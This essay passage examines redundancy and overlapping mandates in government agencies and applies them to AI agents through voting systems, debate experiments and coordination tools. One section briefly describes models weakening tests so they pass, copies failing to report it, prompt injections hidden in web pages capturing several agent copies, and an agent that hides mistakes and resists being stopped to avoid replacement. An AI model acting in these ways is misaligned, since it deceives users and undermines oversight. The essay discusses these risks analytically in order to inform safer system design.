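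Webber thought the region also escaped because travelers, employers and transit agencies adapted quickly, and because this was not the much larger earthquake that seismologists expected. He admitted that nobody had planned the parallel routes as a hedge. Planners normally aimed for just enough capacity to carry the expected traffic. The earthquake is good evidence that spare routes help in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about whether it is better for separate organizations to run them or for one to own them all.

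### Repeated attempts and votes among AI agents

Duplicating an AI agent is far easier than duplicating a railroad. A developer can send one model the same request several times and usually get different replies, because the model picks words partly at random. If the developer can check the replies, for example by running tests on a computer program, they can keep trying until one passes. The formula *pⁿ* then applies directly, if the failures are independent and the tests are sound. Otherwise, the developer can take a vote among the replies.

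In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to an extremely long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would make more than a thousand mistakes, and a single wrong move spoils the solution.

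The MAKER system starts by splitting the task as finely as possible, so that each AI agent makes one move. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The next agent starts from that position without seeing the earlier reasoning, so it has less irrelevant text to confuse it.

MAKER then applies redundancy to every move. At least three copies of the model answer the same question, and MAKER keeps asking until one answer leads every other by three votes. If a copy is wrong with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, the vote goes wrong with probability

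*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*),

where *k* is the required lead. For small *p* this is close to *pᵏ*, so requiring a lead of three works much like having three independent duplicates. With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3, a vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the chance of any failure in the whole puzzle is about one in a thousand. A worse model needs a larger lead. If it is wrong one time in ten, a lead of eight gives about a 98 percent chance of finishing without an error.

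The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain practical, but only if the task is split finely. If each AI agent had to make 100 moves with a 1 percent error rate per move, only about 37 percent of the replies would be entirely correct. MAKER would then need many more replies to find enough that matched, and the number needed rises exponentially with the number of moves in each piece.

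MAKER's last component discards suspect replies, those that are too long or in the wrong format, before they count as votes. It requests a new reply instead of trying to repair the old one. In one long reply, the model misread the position, found that its options contradicted the rules, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. These long replies were rare, so discarding them made little difference to the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

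MAKER completed all the moves without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because three or more votes from it cost less than using a stronger model. The great majority of moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18. On that move, some copies mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But they recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted their votes as two different answers, which presumably helped the correct answer win. Meyerson and colleagues treat this case as a warning that errors can be correlated.

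MAKER's success supports Landau's claim that a system can be much more reliable than its parts, but the task was unusually favorable. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They also supplied the strategy, so the AI agents only had to follow it.

### Which tasks have an answer to vote on

Voting suits tasks where independent attempts should reach the same result and the right result is more common than any wrong one. Examples include reading the total from an invoice, adding a column of figures, and deciding which of five departments should handle a complaint. Voting makes errors more likely if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives that answer 60 percent of the time, the majority vote of three attempts will be wrong 65 percent of the time.

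Some tasks have no single answer to vote on. If a shop asks five AI agents to write an apology to its customers, it will get five different letters, each with one vote. The same happens with a business strategy, a research idea or the design of a large program. Another AI agent could group similar replies or choose the best, but then the result depends on that agent's judgment. Von Neumann had a related problem, because the components that counted his votes could fail too. MAKER mostly avoids this problem because ordinary software can compare two lists of numbers exactly.

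Meyerson and colleagues call the open-ended part of a task "insight", as opposed to execution, and see it as the main challenge for future versions of their system. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had some AI agents propose ways to divide the problem and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. Turning an open question into multiple choice like this could work for other tasks, but only if one of the proposals is good and the voters can recognize it, both of which are fairly likely in arithmetic.

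Work from 2026 supports a similar boundary. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of when cross-checking keeps errors from building up, and treats MAKER as a large-scale example. The theory excludes most debates among AI agents, because a debate message can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Voters in MAKER cannot persuade one another because they never see each other's votes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) notes that sampling several answers helps where the answers are informative, while searching among possible plans depends on what evaluates them. Plans can also go out of date during a long task, and a vote taken at the start would not prevent that.

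Voting is also awkward when an action changes the world. Three AI agents can each suggest how much to refund a customer, but if all three send the refund, the shop pays three times. The vote therefore has to come before the action, as in MAKER, where copies propose a move and only the winning proposal counts. That isn't always possible, because an AI agent may need to run a command to find out what it does. For such tasks, *AgentRewind* (2026) instead helps a single AI agent recover after a mistake has disrupted its work, which raised success rates on long tasks with several models. A developer who can easily undo an action has less need to get three proposals beforehand, but a payment or a sent email may be impossible to take back.

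## The case for overlap as a check on delegates

A backup protects a principal against a delegate that tries to do its job and fails. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s that a second delegate can also help in a less obvious case, when the first could do the job but would rather spend the money on something else or please the firms it regulates. They reason that delegates who share a mandate may compete, expose each other's misconduct, and argue against each other in front of the principal. Farber and O'Connell (2016) write in *Agencies as Adversaries* that conflict between agencies is sometimes "a feature, not a bug", and complain that most scholars treat it as a problem to solve.

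### Competition and exposure

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of an agency wants a large budget because pay, staff and prestige tend to rise with it. The legislature knows how much it values the agency's work but not what the work costs. An agency with no rival can therefore offer a budget and a level of output that the legislature barely prefers to nothing.

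Suppose the first food inspection is worth $100 to the legislature, each further one is worth $1 less, and every inspection costs $60. The legislature should buy 40, which are worth about $3,200 and cost $2,400. A monopoly agency can offer 80 for $4,800 and refuse to provide fewer. Those 80 inspections are worth only about $4,800, so the public gains almost nothing. A rival that offered 40 for $2,400 would break the monopoly.

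According to Miller and Moe, this idea became central to a movement among economists and political scientists for more competition and privatization in public services. But it depends on agencies wanting more work, and often they don't. Rivalry won't discipline two agencies that would both be glad to lose the task. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, repeats the political scientist James Q. Wilson's examples of the FBI resisting taking on narcotics investigations and the Navy and Air Force neglecting the transport of troops and equipment.

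A rival can also tell the principal, or the public, what a delegate would prefer to hide. In Farber and O'Connell's example, the CIA wanted Hillary Clinton's emails labeled top secret where they referred to its drone operations, although the press had discussed the program widely. The State Department resisted several such demands from the intelligence agencies, with some success. It was presumably protecting itself in part, since Clinton had been its head, but a rival can be a useful check even when it acts out of self-interest.

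Disagreement may also leave a record that outsiders can use. In 2011 the head of the FDA found that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to girls of any age. The Secretary of Health and Human Services ordered the FDA to refuse permission anyway. A federal judge later drew on evidence of this dispute, found a strong showing of "bad faith and improper political influence", and ordered the FDA to allow the sales. The secretary was the FDA's superior, not its rival, but the judge would have had less evidence if one official had made the whole decision.

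### Capture and advocacy

Regulated firms sometimes win over their regulator, for instance by hinting at well-paid jobs for lenient officials. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1999) shows how splitting the regulator can help. In its model, each of two regulators learns only part of what there is to know about a firm. Neither can hide as much as a single regulator who knows everything, so each has less to offer the firm, and the government can spend less on rewarding honesty. In a cruder version, suppose hiding a safety defect is worth $10 million to a drilling company and an inspectorate will keep quiet for $6 million. The company would gain from bribing a single inspectorate, but if there were two, bribing both would cost $12 million, more than the secret is worth.

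An interest group doesn't always have to capture both agencies, though. *The More the Merrier* (Biber, 2012) points out that this depends on the agencies' powers. A group that wants to stop an activity must capture both if either can go ahead with it alone, but if one agency holds a veto, capturing that one is enough.

In *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) dealt with a different problem, how to get people to look for evidence when the principal can reward only the final decision. Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on a pesticide. An investigator who finds strong evidence of harm and equally strong evidence that farmers need the product will leave the legislature undecided, and so will one who never looked. If the legislature rewards investigators whose work leads to a clear decision, someone who has found evidence of harm has a reason to stop looking, or to hide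 any evidence on the other side.

Their solution is to appoint an advocate for each side and reward each one when its side wins, which gives both a reason to keep looking for evidence. The drawback is that advocates hide evidence against their own side, so the principal depends on the opponent to find it. Stephenson, a legal scholar, describes a general tension of this kind in the design of public institutions, between using information efficiently once someone has it and motivating people to gather it.

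The 2010 US financial reform law includes a dispute procedure of this kind. It gave the securities and futures commissions separate duties over swaps, a type of financial contract. If one commission thinks the other has encroached on its duties, it can sue in a federal appeals court, which must not defer to either one's interpretation of the law. The court hears from two well-informed opponents, each with a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's argument.

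### Ting's model of redundancy

Much of the case for redundancy assumes that a delegate behaves the same way whether or not another delegate is doing the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) drops this assumption. In Ting's model, the principal first chooses how many delegates will handle a task, and each delegate then chooses a policy or a level of effort. The delegates have their own preferences, which may be opposed to the principal's, and each has to consider what the others will do.

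A small example with invented numbers shows how the main results can arise. It is narrower than Ting's model, because its delegates choose only how hard to work. The task succeeds if at least one delegate succeeds. A delegate chooses its probability of success, *e*, at a cost to itself of *e*²/2, and it values success at *v*, which lies between 0 and 1. Working alone, it adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained, which happens at *e* = *v*. If a second delegate will succeed with probability *f*, the first one's effort matters only when the second fails, so its best choice falls to

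*e* = *v*(1 − *f*).

A committed delegate, whose aims are close to the principal's, might have *v* = 0.9. A half-hearted one might have *v* = 0.2.

| Who handles the task | Each delegate's chance of success | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One half-hearted delegate | 20% | 20% |
| Two half-hearted delegates | 17% and 17% | 31% |
| One committed delegate | 90% | 90% |
| One committed and one half-hearted | 88% and 2% | 88% |
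| Two committed delegates | 47% and 47% | 72% |

Adding a second half-hearted delegate raises the chance of success by half, because neither would do much alone and so neither has much effort to cut back. Ting found redundancy most useful in this case, where no delegate shares the principal's aims. If one delegate nearly shares them, a second is less useful. Here it even does slight harm, because the half-hearted delegate leaves almost everything to the committed one, which also reduces its effort a little.

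With two committed delegates, the task fails 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one, because each relies on the other. The formula for independent duplicates gives a failure rate of 1 percent because it ignores how delegates respond to each other. The two delegates are unlikely to complain, since each bears little more than a quarter of the burden a single delegate would. Ting also found that collective action problems can make several delegates less effective than one.

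Ting also found that a principal who can end a delegate's jurisdiction may not need redundancy. Suppose the half-hearted delegate will lose its mandate if the task fails, and keeping the mandate is worth 0.7 to it. Success is now worth 0.9 to it in total, so it works as hard as the committed one. The threat has to be believable, which is difficult when Congress would have to pass a law to abolish an agency over the objections of its staff and the people it serves.

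Merging tasks under one agency can also provide discipline. In Ting's 2002 model, each task belongs to only one agency, and the legislature sees results but not what the agencies do. If an agency wants to do less than the legislature would like on two tasks, the legislature can give it both and reserve most of the reward for success on both. This motivates the agency more than a separate reward for each task. But if the agency is too keen on one task, separate budgets are better, because they stop it from spending the other task's money on the one it prefers.

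### When overseers rely on each other

When a principal consists of several people, such as the members of different congressional committees, they can free-ride too. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two committees that oversee one agency's project. The committees can see what the project cost, but not whether a high cost reflects a difficult job or a lazy agency. Either committee can pay for an audit, which may reveal the reason, and both learn the result. Although the committees want the same thing from the agency, they may audit too little because each would like the other to pay.

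In Gailmard's model, better audits can leave the overseers worse off. Suppose the truth is worth 10 to each of two committees, an audit costs 2, and audits work 72 percent of the time. If one committee is already auditing, a second audit raises the chance of learning the truth by just over 20 percentage points, which is worth slightly more than 2. Both committees therefore audit, and their joint gain after costs is 14.4. If audits improve to work 73 percent of the time, a second audit adds just under 20 points, which is worth slightly less than 2. Only one committee then audits, and the joint gain falls to 12.6. The drop is this sudden only because the numbers are close to the threshold at which a second audit stops being worthwhile.

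Gailmard doesn't think neglect is inevitable. A politician who exposes waste gets publicity that other committees can't share, which may be enough reason to investigate. A reviewer in an office usually gets no such reward. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes proposals that still had glaring errors after many people had reviewed them, apparently because each reviewer assumed someone else would read carefully.

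In *Policymaking with Multiple Agencies*, Bils (2019) asks when Congress should split authority over related issues between two agencies and when it should give it all to one. Each agency in the model spends resources on technical information that would also help the other, and can choose whether to share what it learns. Two agencies with similar aims can each leave the research to the other. Merging them prevents this, and the merged agency can use the same research for both issues.

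Agencies that disagree strongly share information less well, and the disagreement distorts their policies. But they may also gather more information, presumably because neither can count on the other to tell it everything. Bils concludes that Congress gets better policy by splitting authority between agencies when they disagree strongly, and may do better by merging them when the disagreement is weak. This is a little counterintuitive, since agencies that get along well seem the safest ones to share a task.

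Ting and Bils therefore both give a principal reason to consider what the delegates want before deciding how many to have. The right number also depends on the kind of work. Bils's agencies have to find things out, and strong disagreement between them motivates research. In Ting's setting, a second delegate helps most when the first can't be trusted to want the right result, whether or not the two disagree with each other.

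### Intelligence analysis and budget forecasts

There is much less evidence than theory. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many reformers wanted to unify the American intelligence agencies. O'Connell (2006), in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, defended some redundancy among them, partly because competition might produce better intelligence about terrorism. However, the 9/11 Commission's report emphasized that duplicated analysis puts more demands on the few organizations that collect technical intelligence, such as the National Security Agency. Rival analysts who depend on the same intercepts are also less independent than they seem.

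James Clapper made O'Connell's point more bluntly in July 2010, shortly before he became director of national intelligence: "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis." The Washington Examiner's *Clapper and the Sprawling Intelligence Bureaucracy* largely agreed and blamed the pursuit of consensus for the 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, though it acknowledged that some agencies' independent analyses of Iraq were also wrong. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented in 2002 from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but the United States invaded anyway. Competition produced a useful warning here, but a warning does little good if the principal doesn't act on it.

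Budget forecasts allow a more systematic test, because researchers can later compare them with what the government collected and spent. Until the mid-1970s, the president's budget office, now called the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had a near monopoly on official forecasts. Congress distrusted the office because it was close to the president, so it set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) as a nonpartisan rival. In *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, Krause and Douglas (2006) tested whether competition from CBO improved OMB's forecasts.

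Krause and Douglas compared forecasts by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with the actual figures for fiscal years 1947 to 2001, allowing for economic and political conditions. Before the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) existed, each extra $10 billion of revenue growth that OMB predicted was associated with about $6 billion of actual growth. Afterwards, it was associated with roughly none. For spending, the corresponding figure fell from about $4.5 billion to $0.5 billion. Competition from CBO did not make OMB more accurate, and Krause and Douglas conclude that OMB's forecasts often got worse.

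The evidence that competition did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The decline in these comparisons was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although one version of a separate test, on the size of spending changes, showed a significant decline. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the effect of CBO from that of the inflation and recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, which would have made anyone's forecasts worse.

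Krause and Douglas think CBO and OMB copied each other. From 1977 to 2001 the correlation between their forecast errors was 0.91 for revenue and 0.86 for spending. An office that is wrong looks less incompetent if its rival made the same mistake. Disagreeing can hurt even an office that is right. Some Republicans in Congress used OMB's figures to punish CBO for methods they considered too conservative.

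Copying is plausible, but these correlations don't prove it, because two offices working independently would also both fail to predict the same recession. Krause and Douglas ran a further test with controls and found correlations of up to 0.99, but that doesn't prove copying either. The test uses each office's forecasts to explain the same actual changes in revenue and spending. Neither office's forecasts explained much, so the unexplained parts were bound to be similar whether or not the offices copied.

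The test also covers only short-range forecasts, where errors soon become obvious. Krause and Douglas expect less copying in long-range forecasts, which are harder to judge. Congress may also have wanted CBO as a check on the president more than as a source of better forecasts. A president who presents a convenient figure now faces a second one from an office that doesn't work for the White House, which could be valuable even if the two figures are usually about equally accurate.

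### Doran's objection

In all these models, a principal chooses the number of delegates for a purpose. CBO fits that description fairly well, but most redundant programs don't if, as Doran argues, they are by-products of committees protecting their territory. The committees can keep these programs going because they have considerable power to block amendments and dominate negotiations between the two chambers. A majority that would prefer fewer programs may therefore never get to vote for that.

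This matters more when overlap is meant as a check than when it is meant as insurance. An accidental backup can still work in an emergency, but an accidental rival is useful only if it happens to have the right aims, since nobody chose them for that purpose. Two committees that serve the same farmers, for example, may create two programs whose managers want much the same thing. That is the case in which Bils would consider a merger. If one committee cares about farmers and the other about wildlife, their programs may check each other quite well by accident.

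Doran treats overlapping committees as one cause of redundancy. They hand out favors to interest groups, but they also encourage legislators to become experts and bring Congress better information. Doran's preferred reform would let committees keep their current subjects but limit their power to protect their own proposals. Several committees could then design rival programs, and Congress would adopt fewer of them. In effect, proposals would compete instead of agencies, and a losing proposal wastes much less money than a losing agency.

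### What the mechanisms need from AI agents

Niskanen's argument applies only if the delegate gains from a bigger budget and the principal can't see the costs. An AI agent doesn't keep the money it spends, and its user can usually see how many tokens it used. But the company that sells the model gains from higher spending. If an AI agent uses 200,000 tokens to fix a bug that needed 50,000, a second copy of the agent will probably use about as many. The user would learn more by trying another company's model.

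A second delegate can expose misconduct only if it notices the misconduct and has a reason to report it. Agencies often have a reason because they want each other's jurisdiction or need to protect their reputations. An AI agent can be told to report problems. But if a model tends to make tests pass by weakening them, a second copy may also treat a weakened test as acceptable and not report it.

Outsiders can try to win over an AI agent with a prompt injection, rather than the job offer they might use to bribe a person. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in a web page or file, to do something the agent's user didn't ask for. Two copies of an agent that read the same page may both obey, so an attacker could capture both with one message. This undermines the advantage of separation that Laffont and Martimort found. Letting only one copy read the page would help, as would using different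 models.

Free-riding may be easier to prevent among AI agents than among government agencies. No one can keep the FDA from knowing that FSIS exists, but a developer can give two AI reviewers the same code without telling either about the other. In the example based on Ting's model, two committed delegates who each believed they were alone would each succeed 90 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, the task would fail only 1 percent of the time. The same approach works for Gailmard's committees if neither expects to see the other's audit. It is unclear how much AI agents reduce their effort when they know another agent has the same task, but keeping them unaware of each other takes little effort.

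It is also easier to end the mandate of an AI agent than that of a government agency. A user can stop an AI agent in the middle of a job, keep its files and start another agent, while ending an agency's mandate takes a vote in Congress. This makes Ting's alternative to redundancy more practical, but it works differently with AI agents. The threat of dismissal motivates an agency because its staff want to keep their jobs. An AI agent that worked harder to avoid being replaced would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist being stopped, which few users would want. It is safer to replace an agent that does poor work, using better instructions or a different model, than to motivate it with the threat of replacement.

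The spread of preferences is the hardest thing to reproduce with AI agents. Copies of one model with the same instructions have the same aims, so if those aims differ from the user's, no copy has a reason to object. Assigning roles partly fixes this. A user deciding whether to change payment providers can tell one AI agent to argue for the change and another to argue against it, which takes only a sentence each. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates needed rewards to search for evidence, whereas an AI agent will usually search on behalf of whichever side it is given.

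### Experiments with opposed AI agents

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time and AI judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without the debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. These results are encouraging for advocacy, but the debaters could quote the story, and many real disputes have no text that settles them.

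In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues moved to harder subjects. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to a single adviser. Those who heard both sides were 4 to 10 percent more accurate, depending on the subject. On COVID-19, the improvement was larger for people who already held mainstream beliefs than for skeptics, so people's earlier opinions still influenced their judgments.

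In both experiments the debaters had assigned sides. Without assigned sides, AI agents may give way to each other too easily. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of models discuss questions and revise their answers. They found that accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on, and that models often abandoned a correct answer after reading another's faulty reasoning. Such a group resembles the two budget offices in Krause and Douglas's account, although the models have no reputation to protect.

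Assigning sides brings a different problem, overconfidence, which Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They asked models how likely they were to win policy debates against each other. The average estimate was 73 percent at the start and 83 percent by the last round, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100 percent. Confidence rose even when a model was debating an identical copy of itself and had been told that its chance was 50 percent. Assigning roles can make two copies disagree, but their confidence is weak evidence of who is right. The user in the payment example should ignore how sure each AI agent sounds and check the fees and contract terms that they cite.

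## The case for keeping overlap and coordinating it

If a legislature accepts that overlapping mandates waste money but also provide useful backups and checks, it has a reason to keep the overlap and manage it. Freeman and Rossi recommend this for most shared authority. They expect agencies that share a field without coordinating to leave gaps and issue conflicting rules.

### Why merging agencies moves the problem

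Freeman and Rossi agree that some duplicate programs should merge, but they are doubtful about large reorganizations, which rarely get through Congress because committees don't want to lose the agencies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers proposed merging the futures and securities commissions, but Congress kept both. The Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors* lists five administrations, from Lyndon Johnson's to George W. Bush's, that tried to put bank regulation under a single agency, and the country still has several bank regulators. Presidents can't do much without Congress. Richard Nixon created the EPA in 1970 by reorganizing the executive branch, but only Congress could define its powers.

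Disputes may survive a merger. The Department of Homeland Security brought work from more than forty agencies, including customs and immigration enforcement, under a single head, but the merger also created a new boundary, with the Drug Enforcement Administration outside it. GAO found in 2009 that the arrangements for drug cases could still lead to duplicate investigations and put officers in danger. For instance, two undercover teams that don't know about each other might each mistake the other for criminals.

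Merging the financial regulators would similarly turn arguments between agencies into arguments between divisions. The head of a merged body can end an argument with an order, an advantage that Freeman and Rossi may underrate. But the head may know less about the matter than the divisions do, and outsiders may never learn that the divisions disagreed.

### Tools for making agencies consult each other

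Congress can instead require the agency that is about to act to deal with others first. Freeman and Rossi arrange these requirements roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

- **Optional consultation.** The EPA may consult other agencies before it registers a pesticide. It could normally do so anyway, so the provision mainly prevents opponents from arguing that it can't.
- **Mandatory consultation.** An agency planning a project that could harm an endangered species must consult the federal wildlife agencies.
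- **A duty to answer.** Before the EPA issues pesticide rules, it must ask the secretaries of agriculture and health for their opinions. If they reply in writing within 30 days, it must publish their comments along with its response.
- **A default position.** The commission that licenses hydroelectric dams must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law, and it must publish its reasons.
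- **Concurrence.** The Secretary of the Interior can't issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees.

The stricter the requirement, the more work the acting agency has to do before it can act as it wants. Under a duty to answer, it only has to write a reply. Under a default position, it has to justify departing from the other agency's advice, and under concurrence, it has to persuade the other agency to agree.

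The wording of a statute doesn't always show how strong a requirement is. Consultation about endangered species comes close to a veto in practice, because an agency that ignores the wildlife experts risks penalties and is likely to lose in court.

Agencies can also coordinate by written agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding. In 1954 the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would bring a case over a given prescription drug advertisement. Under a 2009 agreement, the EPA took the lead on energy ratings for appliances and the Department of Energy on ratings for buildings. Such agreements can remove duplication without a new law, but courts rarely enforce them, and an unhappy agency can stop cooperating.

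A signed agreement can do little to coordinate agencies, as happened with permits for power lines on federal land. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the nine signed another agreement, which set deadlines, required a single shared record, and moved the lead on federal land from the Department of Energy to the departments that managed most of that land. Freeman and Rossi credit the new agreement with preventing needless duplication, but they base this on its terms rather than on how long approvals took.

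### The joint rule on vehicle emissions and fuel economy

Joint rules bind agencies more tightly, because two or more agencies write a regulation together and courts can enforce it. They are uncommon, with 139 issued in 2010, or 3.9 percent of all federal rules that year.

Freeman and Rossi's main example is car regulation. After the Supreme Court's 2007 decision on greenhouse gases, carmakers faced three sets of standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards in miles per gallon, the EPA was about to limit greenhouse gases in grams per mile, and California had its own greenhouse gas limits, which thirteen other states had adopted. In May 2009 President Obama announced that the two federal agencies would set their standards together.

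The two federal standards measure nearly the same thing. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases roughly 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide, so a car that travels 35.5 miles on a gallon emits about 250 grams per mile. Those were the averages the joint rule aimed for by 2016. But the laws behind the standards differed in ways that could have caught manufacturers out:

- The EPA could give credit for better air conditioning, which NHTSA's statute made harder to count. A manufacturer might therefore have met one standard and missed the other with the same cars.
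- NHTSA let manufacturers pay fines instead of complying, and some European makers of high-performance cars had routinely done so. The EPA had no power to accept fines as a substitute.
- The agencies used different computer models to estimate what cleaner technology would cost and how quickly it would spread. These estimates largely determine how strict a standard can be.

Staff from the EPA and NHTSA met regularly, often daily, and formed joint technical teams. The agencies gave small-volume manufacturers another way to comply, so those companies no longer had to rely on paying fines. The EPA adopted NHTSA's time limits on credits, which let a manufacturer apply credits from a good year to a shortfall up to five years later or three years earlier. Both agencies accepted the same tests and reports. They also had to take each other's concerns seriously. NHTSA worried that strict standards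 would lead to smaller, less safe cars, while the EPA stressed the urgency of climate change.

The rule shows that two agencies with different statutes can produce one workable set of requirements. It is weaker evidence that agencies will do this on their own, because the president wanted the rule, the major manufacturers promised not to challenge it in court, and California agreed to accept compliance with the federal standards. Freeman is also not a neutral observer, because she worked on several of the article's examples as a White House adviser. The article itself says that when agencies are in serious conflict, someone must have the power to settle the dispute.

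### Coordination without a superior

Chisholm is more skeptical of formal coordination. He observed and questioned transit staff in the Bay Area, and concluded that they coordinated a great deal through informal contacts, agreements and norms of returning favors, none of which appear on an organization chart. For example, a bus planner might delay a timetable change until the train timetable has changed, and expect similar help next time. Critics who wanted to merge the area's seventeen transit systems into three or four had assumed that separate organizations must be uncoordinated.

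Chisholm thinks such contact often works better than a common superior because the people involved understand the technical problem and can adjust the arrangement when conditions change. Merging organizations may also tie together decisions that have little to do with each other. If a bus line and a train line meet at one station, their planners need to agree on the timetable there, but not on how each service buys parts or trains its mechanics.

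The argument holds only if the organizations depend on each other in some way, because that gives their staff a reason to talk. Only a close look at the work can show how much they do. Central schemes can work well when the task is known and doesn't change, but they handle surprises badly. Neither informal contact nor a merger will remove a real conflict of interest. If a new station would help one city at another's expense, the two cities' planners may still disagree after a year of talking.

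Chisholm's evidence comes only from the Bay Area and Washington, D.C., and he developed his theory while collecting the evidence, so the same cases can't independently test it. San Francisco's utilities manager also complained that the transit systems couldn't agree on "the simplest things".

Freeman and Rossi accept that informal coordination is common and useful. They describe officials from several departments who met over lunch for 25 years to compare notes on shared problems. But they note that such groups lack fixed members and duties, and that outsiders can't easily see what they decide. Formal and informal coordination can support each other. Chisholm himself says that informal dealings help build the consensus that formal schemes need, and a published rule can then preserve the result after the people who worked it out retire.

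### Banks that chose their regulator

Coordination can also be the wrong remedy. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2020) examine reformers' complaints after the 2008 crisis that bank regulators duplicated each other's work, that they treated banks inconsistently, and that banks could shop for the most lenient regulator. The 2010 reform law addressed the first two complaints by requiring more coordination, but Camacho and Glicksman think that separating the regulators' mandates more clearly might have worked better than the weak form of coordination Congress chose.

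Camacho and Glicksman argue that banks shopped for lenient regulators because of a lack of overlap, though reformers blamed this on overlap as well. A bank gains from choosing a lenient regulator only if the choice frees it from a strict one. Suppose a strict regulator requires $10 of capital for every $100 a bank lends, and a lenient one requires $8. A bank that can choose between them will hold $8, but if both have authority over it, it must hold $10. If Congress merely tells the regulators to consult each other, the bank can keep holding $8 until the lenient one raises its requirement.

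Some banks seem to have switched regulators to escape discipline. The Cato Institute (2009) quotes a *Washington Post* review that found at least 30 banks had avoided federal action since 2000 by moving to state supervision. Cato defends the choice, arguing that regulators behave more responsibly when banks can leave. Banks also switch for ordinary reasons. In *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin, 2019), a spokesman for Fifth Third Bank says it moved from a state charter to a national one because one national examiner would be more efficient than several state ones. According to the Mercatus Center, rules now limit switching by a poorly performing bank while a regulator is correcting its problems, but other banks remain mostly free to move.

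Mullin notes that the original Federal Reserve Act gave both the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency authority over national banks, but that this overlap soon disappeared. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, objects that the Comptroller and the federal deposit insurer still both examine the same national banks, and wants less duplication. That objection is fair if the second examination only repeats the first. But if the second examiner can enforce a stricter standard, banks gain less by shopping for a lenient regulator, and that may be worth the cost of the extra examination.

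### What coordination does to independence

Coordination usually means sharing information, which can make agencies' mistakes more alike. In the car rule, NHTSA updated its model with the EPA's research, and the two agencies adopted common figures. Freeman and Rossi see no loss of independence, because each agency kept its own model. But comparing two models that use the same figures can reveal errors in calculation, not errors in the figures themselves. If the EPA underestimates the price of a better transmission, both models will underestimate the cost of a strict standard.

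Freeman and Rossi also consider whether agencies might collude. If Congress forbids one agency to spend money on a project, for example, a partner without that restriction could pay for it in the name of sharing resources. Staff who work together closely may become reluctant to criticize each other. Freeman and Rossi expect the agencies to stay watchful, since each will share the blame for a bad joint result. That seems right while the result is still uncertain, but once something has gone wrong, shared blame can give both agencies a reason to hide it.

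Agencies can limit the damage by coordinating procedures and data but making their initial estimates separately. They can agree early on who will act, what forms an applicant must file and which raw data they will both use. Each can then write down its estimate before it sees the other's. If they later negotiate a single standard because car manufacturers need one, the principal will still know how far apart the estimates were. In intelligence analysis, the principal may be better off with two opinions, so the agencies might not need to agree at all.

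### The same tools for AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, is a detailed proposal for coordinating AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, imagine large markets in which AI agents hire one another, and sometimes people, to do parts of a task. Most of their ideas also apply to a small team with one orchestrator. In the team building a shop's payment page, the agencies' tools might look like this:

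| Agencies' tool | Equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Optional consultation | A worker may message the security worker |
| Mandatory consultation | A worker must send the security worker its plan before it edits the login code |
| Duty to answer | The worker must record a reply to each objection |
| Default position | The worker follows the security advice unless a test shows that it would break the page |
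| Concurrence | Software blocks the release until the testing and security agents both approve |
| Written agreement | A shared list shows which worker has claimed which file |
| Joint rule | The payment and database workers settle on one date format that both must use |

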